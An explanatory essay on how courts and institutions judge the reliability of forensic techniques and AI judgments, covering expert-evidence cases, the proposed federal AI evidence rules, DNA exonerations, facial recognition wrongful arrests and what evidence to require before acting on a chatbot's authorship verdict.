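Precedent is normally a good reason to rule the same way, because similar cases should have similar outcomes, but ruling that a technique is admissible does not test its accuracy. If the first court to admit a technique had no accuracy data, later courts gain none by citing its ruling.

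Other features of the system made such rulings hard to reverse. Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), federal appeal courts overturn a trial judge's decision on whether to admit expert testimony only if the judge abused their discretion. Appeal courts can therefore uphold opposite rulings on the same technique. Criminal defendants often cannot afford an expert to explain what is wrong with the evidence. Judges who had doubts often admitted the technique anyway and relied on cross-examination to expose its flaws.

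A court that examines the studies behind a technique may limit what an expert can say, as Maryland's Supreme Court did for firearms comparison in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). A jury had convicted Kobina Abruquah of murder after an examiner testified that bullets from the scene came from his revolver. The court reviewed the error-rate research, including the dispute over inconclusive answers and the finding that different examiners often reached different conclusions about the same bullets. It ruled four to three that the examiner could tell the jury whether the marks were consistent with that gun, but could not state without qualification that the gun had fired the bullets, and it ordered a new trial. The dissenting judges would have left the dispute over the studies to the trial judge and the jury.

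Saying that bullets are "consistent with" a gun is more honest than saying they "came from" it, but it has the same weakness as a linguist's list of similarities. A jury still needs to know how many other guns would leave marks consistent with those on the bullets.

Other courts remain divided, so whether a jury hears that a gun matched still depends heavily on where the trial takes place. In February 2023, an Illinois trial judge excluded firearms matching altogether in *People v. Winfield*. Later that year, a federal appeals court upheld a firearms examiner's testimony in *United States v. Hunt*. In 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals ruled in *State v. Adams* that prosecutors had not shown the standard method to be scientifically valid.

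### An expert who asked Copilot

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court that handles wills and trusts issued an early ruling on an expert's use of a chatbot. A beneficiary claimed that a trustee had lost money by keeping a property in the Bahamas. The beneficiary's expert used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of the damages. On the witness stand, the expert could not remember what he had asked Copilot, or explain how it worked or which sources it had used.

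The judge then tried Copilot himself. He asked what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. Copilot returned a different answer on each of three court computers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge wrote that the variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the response was that experts should check them.

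The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly matter in most damages claims. A more serious problem is that nobody could reconstruct the expert's question or check the steps behind the answer, although a simple spreadsheet could have done the calculation and shown every step. Even three identical answers would have shown only that Copilot was consistent, since it could have used the wrong fund prices each time.

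The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should then hold a Frye hearing on its admissibility. He had other reasons to reject the expert's figures, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Disclosure is still a sensible minimum, because the other side needs to know what the AI was asked in order to test its answer.

A Texas trial in 2026 showed why the wording of the question matters. Victims of a factory explosion were suing the manufacturer 3M, and their lawyers said 3M's expert had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, one of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." A chatbot that follows this instruction will produce an argument for 3M regardless of the facts. The lawyers could make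 that point to the jury because they had found the prompt.

### A video with sixteen times the pixels

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), Joshua Puloka was charged with shooting three people dead outside a bar near Seattle. The defence offered as evidence a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with commercial AI software. The prosecution's forensic video analyst found that the enhanced version contained about 16 times as many pixels as the original.

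Software of this kind adds pixels that the camera did not record, estimating what fine detail should look like from patterns learned from other footage. It can turn a grey smudge into a crisp object in someone's hand without adding any information about what the person was holding. The added detail may be right, but a viewer cannot tell which parts came from the camera.

Washington uses the Frye test, so the judge asked whether forensic video analysts accepted the technique. He found that they did not and excluded the enhanced video, though the jury could still see the original. He also thought the enhanced video would confuse the jury and lead to a "trial within a trial" about the software.

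The Frye test worked fairly well here because the judge consulted specialists in forensic video, who had reason to care whether the details were real. Film-makers might have told him, truthfully, that they use such software routinely, but that had no bearing on whether it was accurate. If researchers measure how often enhancement changes what viewers think they see, a court might decide differently about a particular program.

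### Proposed Rule 707

In Weber and in the 3M trial, a human expert testified, so the rules on experts applied to the software's output. Those rules leave a gap when nobody offers an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes an article in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but "has no idea how the system works".

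Furman chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that advises the federal judiciary. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the committee recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

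Critics disagreed about what was wrong with it:

- **It is unnecessary.** The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).
- **It is too vague.** The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally "machine-generated".
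- **It will backfire.** The same group argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

The second complaint is partly unfair, because the draft applied only to output that would need an expert if a person gave the same opinion, so a printed phone bill would not qualify. But many commentators found the term too broad, and Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Some also feared that the rule would let AI evidence in without an expert, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this".

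Commentators disagreed about whether AI evidence was being offered without experts. One witness searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. These accounts could both be true. The witness looked specifically for generative AI, and facial recognition is usually a different kind of AI. Many criminal cases also end in a guilty plea without any written ruling on the evidence, so a search of case law could miss them.

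Bellin prefers to change the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from reporting what someone else told them. If the definition of hearsay included statements by AI, the officer could not repeat ChatGPT's conclusion unless an exception applied. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But courts exclude much hearsay precisely because the speaker isn't there to answer questions, which weakens the objection. It would be harder to decide which exceptions make sense for a machine. For example, one exception covers statements against the speaker's own interest because people rarely lie to harm themselves, but that reasoning does not apply to a chatbot.

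### The version held back in 2026

On 7 May 2026, the committee settled on a revised draft but decided not to publish it for comment. It told its parent committee in June that experts in technology and law should examine the draft first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

The revision replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It requires advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate.

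The draft's explanatory note suggests that a judge examine whether the training data were representative of the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually find that the party offering it has not shown it to be reliable. An expert could still overcome this problem by describing how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies with a low error rate.

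That last provision is important for language models because their developers can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. It allows a judge to rely on measured accuracy, much as black-box studies of fingerprint examiners do. Critics could reasonably object that an error rate alone gives a defendant little to challenge in his own case. The note only partly addresses this concern, by including the question of whether the other side has had access to the system and enough information about how it works.

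Suppose a writer sues a critic for libel, and the critic offers as evidence a chatbot's verdict that a machine wrote the writer's story. Under the revised draft, an editor who had only typed in the question could not lay the foundation needed to admit the verdict. The critic would normally need an expert and have to show how often that model was right about similar stories.

### Deepfakes and the October meeting

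The committee opened its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 with a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video made with AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told the committee she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Her prediction is about images, so it does not contradict the good results of text detectors. She knows the subject well because her work at OpenAI includes methods for recording where content came from, but those methods are also the main alternative to detection.

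The committee also had a working draft of a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). At present, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognises the voice often meets that standard. Under the draft, an opponent would first have to produce real evidence that generative AI had fabricated the recording. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The first step is meant to stop people from casting doubt on inconvenient videos just by calling them fake.

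Judges have seen few disputes over alleged deepfakes so far. Of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey by the judiciary's research centre, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. But the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to a federal indictment, which prosecutors later dropped. Nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment before anyone challenges it.

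Neither draft has become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on lawyers and how to define AI. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a definition written in 2026 may fit the systems of 2030 badly. But in the meantime, each trial judge has to work out how the older rules apply.

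### Decisions outside the courtroom

These rules do not bind schools, employers or publishers. A university panel can consider a detector's score without asking for its error rate, and a magazine can reject a story because an editor dislikes the first sentence.

A person harmed by such a decision can sometimes go to court, but the court may not consider whether the technique works. In Britain, when an employer dismisses someone for misconduct, an employment tribunal applies the test from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978). It mainly considers whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. An employer can pass this test and still be wrong about who wrote the anonymous complaint. In most of the United States, a private employer can usually dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so a worthless authorship test may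 never come before a judge.

American public universities must give students notice and some kind of hearing before expelling them, but the hearing doesn't have to follow Rule 702. The Texas instructor who asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' papers could act on its answers at once, although a judge applying Daubert would have had good reason to exclude them.

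## How wrongful outcomes are found and counted

AI judgments do not yet have an independent check comparable to DNA testing in criminal cases, so a university that fails a student based on a chatbot's judgment may never find out that it was wrong. American courts had much the same problem for most of the twentieth century, because a person convicted on a mistaken forensic match seldom had an independent way to prove the mistake. That changed in 1989, when DNA testing first cleared a convicted person in the United States. DNA testing has since overturned hundreds of convictions and exposed the weakness of forensic techniques that judges had admitted for decades.

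### DNA as an answer key

A DNA profile records a person's DNA at places in the genome where people tend to differ. If the profile of semen from a rape differs from the convicted man's, and nobody doubts that the rapist left the semen, then the man is innocent, whatever the hair examiner or the eyewitness told the jury. The DNA result does not depend on their evidence, so it can be used as ground truth to check whether they were right.

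Few cases can end in a DNA exoneration. Cole, Meterko and colleagues (2022), in *The Contribution of Forensic and Expert Evidence to DNA Exoneration Cases*, list six conditions. The perpetrator must have left enough genetic material to analyse, and everyone must agree that it came from the perpetrator. There must have been no adequate DNA test before the trial, and the trial must have ended in a conviction. Someone must have preserved the material, and a later test must give a clear result. Forgeries and drive-by shootings usually fail the first condition. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University lists 455 DNA exonerations in the United States, a small and unrepresentative sample of the cases in which forensic examiners have testified.

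### The FBI's review of hair comparison

An examiner uses a microscope to compare more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene with those of perhaps 50 hairs from the suspect. If the features agree, the examiner calls the hairs "consistent". This means the suspect is one of the people who could have left the hair, but there might be ten such people or ten million. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that nobody had the data to tell how many.

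FBI examiners often implied that very few people could have left a particular hair. At Donald Gates's trial in 1982, an examiner testified that Gates's hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. DNA tests cleared Gates in 2009, and by 2012 they had helped to clear two more men whom FBI hair examiners had linked to crimes. The tests showed that none of the hairs used against one of these men, Santae Tribble, was his and that one of the hairs came from a dog.

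The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). They chose cases from before 2000, when the FBI began routinely testing hairs for DNA. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) counts nearly 3,000 cases in which FBI examiners may have reported on hair or testified about it. The reviewers read the transcript of the examiner's testimony if a case went to trial, but had only the laboratory report if the defendant pleaded guilty.

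The review progressed slowly. Many of the trials were at least 30 years old, and NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* describes finding the transcripts as a major obstacle. According to Innocence Project's *Bumps in the Road for Hair Microscopy Case Review*, the review stopped for a time after finding errors in nearly every case, and resumed when the Justice Department ordered it to.

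Before they began, the four organisations had to agree on what counted as an error. An examiner could properly exclude someone as the source of a hair, or include him in a pool of possible sources "of unknown size", as NACDL (2016) explains. The reviewers looked for three ways of going further:

- **Naming one source.** The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from the defendant and nobody else.
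- **Inventing odds.** The examiner gave a probability, or called such a match rare, without data to support it.
- **Citing experience.** The examiner mentioned how many hairs he had compared, and how seldom he had failed to tell two people apart, to make the match sound stronger.

By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases. In 268 of them an examiner had testified against a defendant at trial, and in 257 of those (96%) the testimony contained at least one such error. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine of these defendants had already been executed. In a 2018 update, the figure was 93% of 484 cases.

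These percentages measure how often examiners overstated their findings, not how often their matches were wrong. An examiner can exaggerate a match that happens to be right, so, as Cole and colleagues point out, a 96% rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any false positive rate from 0% to 100%. An examiner can also describe an unsound comparison in appropriate terms. In the Central Park jogger case, an examiner testified that a hair on one of the accused boys "could have" come from the victim, which the FBI would call appropriate wording. An FBI unit chief later said that the hairs were not suitable for comparison.

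In *Forensic Testimony Archaeology* (2023), a study for the US National Institute of Justice, Morgan complains that people have used the review to dismiss hair comparison as junk science. He notes that fingerprint examiners used to testify to a zero error rate, so a similar review could fault almost all of their old testimony, although fingerprint comparison is far more accurate. He is right that the 96% figure can't measure accuracy. But exaggeration matters more when the underlying evidence is weak, and the FBI's own DNA recheck had shown that hair comparison is weak evidence.

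Careful wording did not necessarily protect defendants either. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's criteria to exonerations in which state or local examiners had linked the defendant to a hair, and found the testimony "appropriate" in 61% of them. They infer that phrases such as "consistent with" were about as damaging as exaggerated testimony. Their sample contains only convictions that were later overturned, so it can't show how much the hair evidence influenced each jury. Still, the inference fits the experiments in which mock jurors convicted more often after hearing any wording that indicated a firearms match.

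By the end of 2023, the FBI had not announced that the review was complete. It had not released the names of the cases, the transcripts or a breakdown by type of error, so outside researchers could not check its judgments. The FBI had trained hundreds of state examiners, and it urged the states to review their own cases. Cole and colleagues know of no more than 17 states that started a review.

### Bite marks and bullet lead

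Bite-mark analysis has a weaker foundation than hair comparison, which at least produced a defensible finding when examiners worded it modestly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, reviewed the research on bite marks, published a draft report in 2022 and finalised it the next year with minor changes. According to a summary by Forensic Resources, the review found a lack of support for three premises: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that analysts can capture and interpret the identifying features. A match depends on all three, so even if every set of teeth were unique, a bite mark would be of little use to an examiner if the skin stretched or swelled after the bite.

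Courts nevertheless admitted the technique for decades, and its effects continue. The Innocence Project's *Jimmie 'Chris' Duncan Is Released After 27 Years on Louisiana’s Death Row* attributes Duncan's conviction to discredited bite mark and pathology testimony and says the crime never occurred.

Comparative bullet-lead analysis had better science behind it. The FBI used it from the 1960s, typically when investigators had a bullet but no gun. Chemists measured trace elements such as antimony and arsenic in the bullet's lead and in the suspect's cartridges. If the amounts matched, an examiner might testify that the bullets had come from the same box.

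In 2004 the National Research Council concluded that the chemical measurements were sound but this use of them was not. A single batch of lead could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, so many people could own cartridges with the same composition. The FBI abandoned the technique in 2005. More precise instruments would not have fixed the problem, because the missing information was how manufacturers had distributed the bullets.

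### Invalid, misapplied or overstated

These histories call for different remedies. Retraining bite-mark examiners doesn't help if skin doesn't hold the information they need. Bullet-lead chemists could have kept measuring, provided that nobody used the results to conclude that bullets came from the same box. Hair examiners needed to claim much less than they did.

A valid method can also give the wrong answer in a particular case. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and held him for two weeks. Spanish police exposed the error by tracing the print to another man. The case showed that several experienced examiners could agree on the wrong person.

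Sometimes the validity of a forensic method hardly matters because the expert never applied it. Gary Nelson spent 11 years on death row in Georgia after the head of a state crime laboratory testified that he had examined a hair from the victim's body and said it must have come from one of about 120 people, including Nelson. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* reports that he had never examined the hair. The FBI had examined it and found it unsuitable for comparison. Prosecutors withheld the FBI's report, and Nelson's lawyers needed ten years to uncover it and other evidence.

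Morgan studied 732 wrongful convictions involving false or misleading forensic evidence, and separated mistaken identifications from misleading reports and testimony, mishandled evidence, and errors by lawyers and police. Mistaken identifications by forensic scientists were a minority of the errors he found. More often, a report or witness miscommunicated a result or left out its limits. When examiners identified the wrong source, the cause was often incompetence, fraud, a poorly run laboratory or a discipline without an adequate scientific basis. He judged that better technology or standards might have prevented about half of the wrongful convictions at the time of trial.

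Morgan acknowledges that hindsight makes such sorting uncertain, and his records were often thin. But the distinction also applies to AI. When a teacher wrongly accuses a student because of a detector's result, the detector may be too inaccurate for anyone to use. Or the detector may be good, but the teacher ran it on text in the wrong language or reported its result of "possibly AI-assisted" as "cheated".

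### What exoneration records can measure

Morgan's cases came from the National Registry of Exonerations, a university project that records every known exoneration in the United States since 1989. By late 2023 it held 3,439 cases, and about a quarter involved false or misleading forensic evidence, according to The Marshall Project (2023).

The share has been higher recently. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* counts 42 forensic cases among that year's 147 known exonerations, or 29%. For 2025 it was 39 of 97, or 40%, according to the Registry's report, which is reproduced in Levy's *April 14* (2026). The share rose because other exonerations fell from 105 to 58, while forensic cases fell only slightly. Groups of drug cases can raise the total in some years, and the Registry expects to discover more exonerations from 2025. The figures are also a poor measure of today's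 laboratories, since exonerations come about nine years after conviction on average.

The count also depends on how forensic error is defined. In 2017 a researcher compared how the Registry and the Innocence Project had classified the same 342 DNA exonerations. The Innocence Project blamed forensic science in 157 cases, while the Registry did so in 133. The two organisations spent five years reconciling their records. They decided, for example, not to count four men who had pleaded guilty to a murder although DNA tests had excluded them, because the tests were correct and the fault lay in concealing the results from the men's lawyers.

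Even fully reconciled, these records are not enough to calculate an error rate. That would also require knowing how many innocent people examiners compared with the evidence and what share of the false matches came to light. The table uses invented figures to show how much the error rate changes with those two unknowns when 100 false matches are on record.

| Innocent people examined | Share of false matches discovered | False matches in all | False positive rate |
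|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 10% |

Cole and colleagues found that hair examiners had reported a possible match in about 70% of cases where the defendant was later exonerated. This figure can't be used as a false positive rate because it leaves out many of the examiners' correct exclusions. When an examiner excludes an innocent suspect, the police may drop the case, and he never becomes an exoneree. The Registry therefore mostly contains people whom the forensic evidence did not clear.

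An exoneration record is still valuable because one well-documented case can refute a claim of infallibility, and similar cases together can help investigators decide where to look. Cole and colleagues counted at least 129 people convicted partly on hair comparison, 15 of whom were sentenced to death. That is ample reason to reopen old files, but The Marshall Project notes that this doesn't happen automatically when a technique is discredited.

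### Arrests after a facial recognition match

The closest equivalent to an exoneration list for AI is journalists' count of people arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched them to a suspect. Police give the software a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and it returns the most similar faces in a database.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a poor security image to his old driving-licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who had seen only the footage, and she picked Williams. Her apparent confirmation added little to the match, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing faces was likely to choose him too. Searches of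 large fingerprint databases create the same danger.

The Washington Post counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. More have come to light since. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. No official body keeps a count, so the documented total is a minimum.

Most of these people could prove their innocence with evidence unrelated to the software. Trevis Williams's phone records placed him miles away. Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police accused of a carjacking, was eight months pregnant, and the woman on the video was not visibly pregnant. Nijeer Parks of New Jersey had a receipt for a money transfer. He has said he considered pleading guilty anyway because his earlier convictions could have meant a long sentence. If he had, his case would probably have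 been counted as a success for the software.

Eight or more wrongful arrests do not give an error rate, and neither do 129 hair cases. Police departments run a great many facial recognition searches and often don't tell defendants that a search led to them. Facial recognition can be very accurate on clear photographs, so many of these wrongful arrests may have happened because officers misapplied a useful method, treating a lead from a blurred image almost as an identification.

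### Cybercheck

The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold police departments reports from Cybercheck, software that it said used machine learning and information from the open internet to place a suspect's devices near a crime. Prosecutors in several U.S. states relied on the reports in murder cases. The company claimed the software was more than 90% accurate, but independent researchers had not tested it on cases with known answers.

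Defence lawyers, notably in Akron, Ohio, asked for the code and data behind Cybercheck's reports but did not get enough to reproduce them. Under this pressure, prosecutors withdrew the reports in some cases, and a New York judge excluded one. By then, some juries had convicted people after hearing Cybercheck evidence.

That does not make those defendants innocent, since a worthless report can identify a guilty person by luck or because detectives already suspected him. But a later reviewer cannot retest a location report that has no underlying data, whereas a laboratory that kept a hair could test it for DNA 30 years later.

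### What incident databases collect

Several projects try to record harm from AI more broadly. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public can submit reports. Editors group those about the same event and note who built the system, who used it and who was allegedly harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news.

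These collections are useful for finding out whether a kind of failure has happened before. A headteacher thinking of asking a chatbot who wrote an essay could learn from one that the Texas A&M–Commerce instructor had tried it. The collections have a lower standard of proof than the Registry, since an incident may rest on one side's account. The Registry requires a legal decision that relieves the person of the conviction, at least partly because of new evidence of innocence.

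Their greater weakness is that they depend on publicity. The Texas case became an incident because students shared the instructor's email and reporters covered it. A false accusation will rarely reach any database if the student accepts it or the college settles it privately. The same is true of cases in which a chatbot wrongly clears a liar. A rise in entries could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that editors have become more interested in the subject.

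### What a later review would need

In a school, newsroom or personnel office, a chatbot's verdict may leave no trace. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot on her phone which of four employees wrote an anonymous complaint. It names one, she starts to notice his faults, and three months later she dismisses him for poor performance. His file does not mention the chatbot, so neither he nor a tribunal knows there is anything to challenge. She may sincerely believe the chatbot played no part in her decision.

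The public knows about Granta's query only because Granta's publisher chose to describe it. People who disclose their use of AI may still lack the details. An expert in a New York trust case, for example, could not remember what he had asked Copilot. A reviewer would need five records.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The question, with everything pasted in | The wording, or a list of suspects, may have steered the answer |
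| The model and its exact version | Accuracy varies widely between versions, and developers withdraw old ones |
| The full answer | A summary may drop the doubts, and asking again may produce a different answer |
| The decision and the other evidence for it | These show how much depended on the verdict |
| The outcome, including any appeal | Drafts, a confession or another suspect may later show who was right |

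The institution would have to keep these records for every query, including those that led to no accusation. A file of accusations alone has the same flaw as an exoneration list, because it does not show how many people were cleared using the method or whether those results were correct.

With a complete log, error rates can be estimated from a modest amount of checking. Suppose a college asks a chatbot whether AI wrote each of 1,000 essays, and the chatbot flags 50. Staff then investigate all 50, plus a random 100 of the other 950, by looking at drafts and interviewing the students. They find that students wrote five of the flagged essays and that AI wrote two of the 100 unflagged ones. Two in 100 suggests that the chatbot missed about 19 of the 950 unflagged essays, which leaves 931 that students wrote. The estimated false positive rate is then 5/(5 + 931), or about 0.5%, while five of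 the 50 flags, or one in ten, were wrong. This tells the college far more than a collection of news stories could, although the number of missed essays is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases.

All this depends on the investigators not knowing which essays the chatbot flagged. The record must also include more than the penalty, because a student may accept a zero to avoid a hearing even if the chatbot was wrong.

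Such a log could itself do harm. It would preserve accusations against innocent people, along with their private writing, and a careless employer might consult it when deciding on promotions. Replacing names with codes, restricting access and setting a fixed date for deletion would reduce the danger. Choosing that date is difficult because mistakes can take a long time to surface. A Pennsylvania jury first convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murder in 1983, and he was exonerated in October 2025, after his lawyers uncovered errors in the forensic analysis of the victim's bullet wounds and evidence that undermined a key witness.

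## What evidence to require before acting on an AI judgment

Good records help people find a mistake after someone has already suffered from it. The history of forensic science also supplies an argument for asking for evidence beforehand:

1. A verdict about a person can harm that person.
2. A verdict's confidence and fluency do not show that it is accurate.
3. Only tests on cases with known answers show how often such verdicts are right.
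4. So anyone who relies on such a verdict should have the results of such tests first.

The first three steps are factual and the fourth is about what people ought to do, so the argument also needs a moral premise, roughly that nobody should risk harming a person by using a method of unknown accuracy. This premise is hard to deny for punishments but less convincing in an emergency. If a school receives an anonymous threat and a chatbot names a pupil, somebody should find out where the pupil is, whatever the chatbot's error rate. The premise would still be a reason against expelling him on the basis of the chatbot's answer.

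Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, describes the personal and societal harm from failures in forensic comparison as extremely serious. Most questions to chatbots carry no such risk. If Claude names the wrong Victorian as the author of an unsigned poem, nobody is harmed. But a correct verdict can also do harm. Desai and colleagues warn that authors could retaliate against reviewers who rejected their papers, and that whistleblowers and survivors of abuse depend on staying anonymous. Better tests do not protect these people, and a more accurate model puts them in more danger.

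In the second step, stated confidence counts as evidence only when combined with the third step. Claude Fable 5.2's confidence was a good guide to whether it had named the right author, but in Lee's study of age, stated confidence mostly reflected which model was answering. A user who reads "90% sure" can't tell which case applies until someone has tested the model's confidence on that kind of question.

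The word "only" in the third step is too strong. If a chatbot reports that a paragraph of an essay appears word for word in a particular magazine article, the teacher can compare the two, and the chatbot's error rate no longer matters. The step holds for verdicts whose reasons the user can't check, such as "a machine wrote this".

Theory can also support a method. *Scientific Guidelines for Evaluating the Validity of Forensic Feature-Comparison Methods* (Faigman, Scurich and Albright, 2023) proposes four things to look for: a plausible account of why the method should work, sound research design, replication by other people, and a valid way to reason from results about groups to a statement about one case. These guidelines are adapted from epidemiology and are not meant as a checklist with a pass mark. It is fairly plausible that a model could name a text's author, since models are trained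 on a great deal of some people's writing. But plausibility is a weak guide, since cusum failed despite its theory and the retina networks worked without one.

### Where the comparison with forensic science fails

Unlike a fingerprint examiner, who answers one kind of question, a chatbot answers any question. It therefore has a separate error rate for each question and population, and nobody will ever measure most of these rates. Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, and the new model identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, notes that the growing use of software in forensic comparison raises its own issues.

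A forensic examiner's conclusion also usually has to satisfy a prosecutor and a judge, whereas a manager can ask a chatbot about her staff in private. Chatbots have no professional body to set standards or strike off incompetent members, but this matters less than it might seem, because forensic professions long defended bite-mark analysis and claims of zero error rates.

AI models are easier to test than human examiners in some ways. A model can judge 36,000 documents, which no examiner could. Everyone who uses the same version with the same settings also gets much the same system, so one good test can serve them all. A study of 200 firearms examiners, by contrast, reveals little about the one who looked at a particular gun. But users also share the model's errors. If it mistakes one student's style for a machine's, it will probably do so in all her courses, and five lecturers may think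 they have five separate reasons to suspect her.

### From a score to a decision

Educational testers have a method for working out what evidence a particular use of a test score needs. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) argues that testers should write out every inference that leads from a person's performance to the resulting decision, then look for evidence on each one, especially the most doubtful.

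Suppose a detector gives a student's essay an AI score of 0.97 and the university fails her. Kane's approach divides this into four inferences.

| Inference | What it claims here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The detector scored her essay | Someone pasted in the assignment sheet as well |
| Generalisation | Other runs and other passages would score about the same | The score drops to 0.4 on a second run |
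| Extrapolation | A model composed the sentences | She composed them and software corrected her grammar |
| Decision | She deserves to fail | The course rules allow the help she had |

A detector's false positive rate is mostly relevant to the third inference, and only if the testers defined "AI" as the university does. Improving the detector does not help with the fourth inference.

AI researchers have begun to examine their own tests in this way. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, argues that the evidence a benchmark has to provide depends on the claim it is used to support. A high score on exam questions supports the claim that a model can answer similar questions, but the claim that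 it reasons well needs much more evidence. Likewise, the tests by Desai and colleagues support the claim that Fable 5.2 recognises many machine-learning reviewers, but not that it recognises writers in general.

### Eight requirements

Forensic practice and educational testing together suggest eight things to ask for before an AI judgment counts against anybody.

The evidence should first state the exact question and the population, because a small difference in either can change the error rate several times over. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 79% of comments on Reddit's forum for the programming language C++, but only 13% on its forum for questions to anthropologists. Language can also affect accuracy. Mikros describes a 2019 study in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English.

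The next requirement is a set of tests on cases from that population whose correct answers are known. The testers should publish an upper bound on the error rate along with the raw counts, including the number of cases the system skipped.

The verdict should also stay the same on a second run and after changes that ought to make no difference. When Desai and colleagues changed only the years mentioned in 190 documents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about who had the ideas, all but one of them to "AI". In Lee's study, Claude Fable 5 did worse when told that the answers came from a biology final, but not detectably worse when they were described neutrally as "a written survey". Testers should therefore try the wordings that real users are likely to choose.

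A model's name is not enough to specify a fixed version, because results also vary with the settings and the app. On comments from Reddit accounts about which it had little knowledge, Fable 5.2 was right 8% of the time at low reasoning effort and 38% at maximum. It gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they queried the model directly. In one early run, the tool quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. A chatbot that correctly identifies a user's own writing may therefore be relying on her account details instead of the text. An institution should record the version, app, settings and prompt, and repeat its tests whenever one of them changes.

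The system needs to be able to answer "cannot tell", and tests should show that it gives this answer more often on cases it would otherwise get wrong than on cases it would get right.

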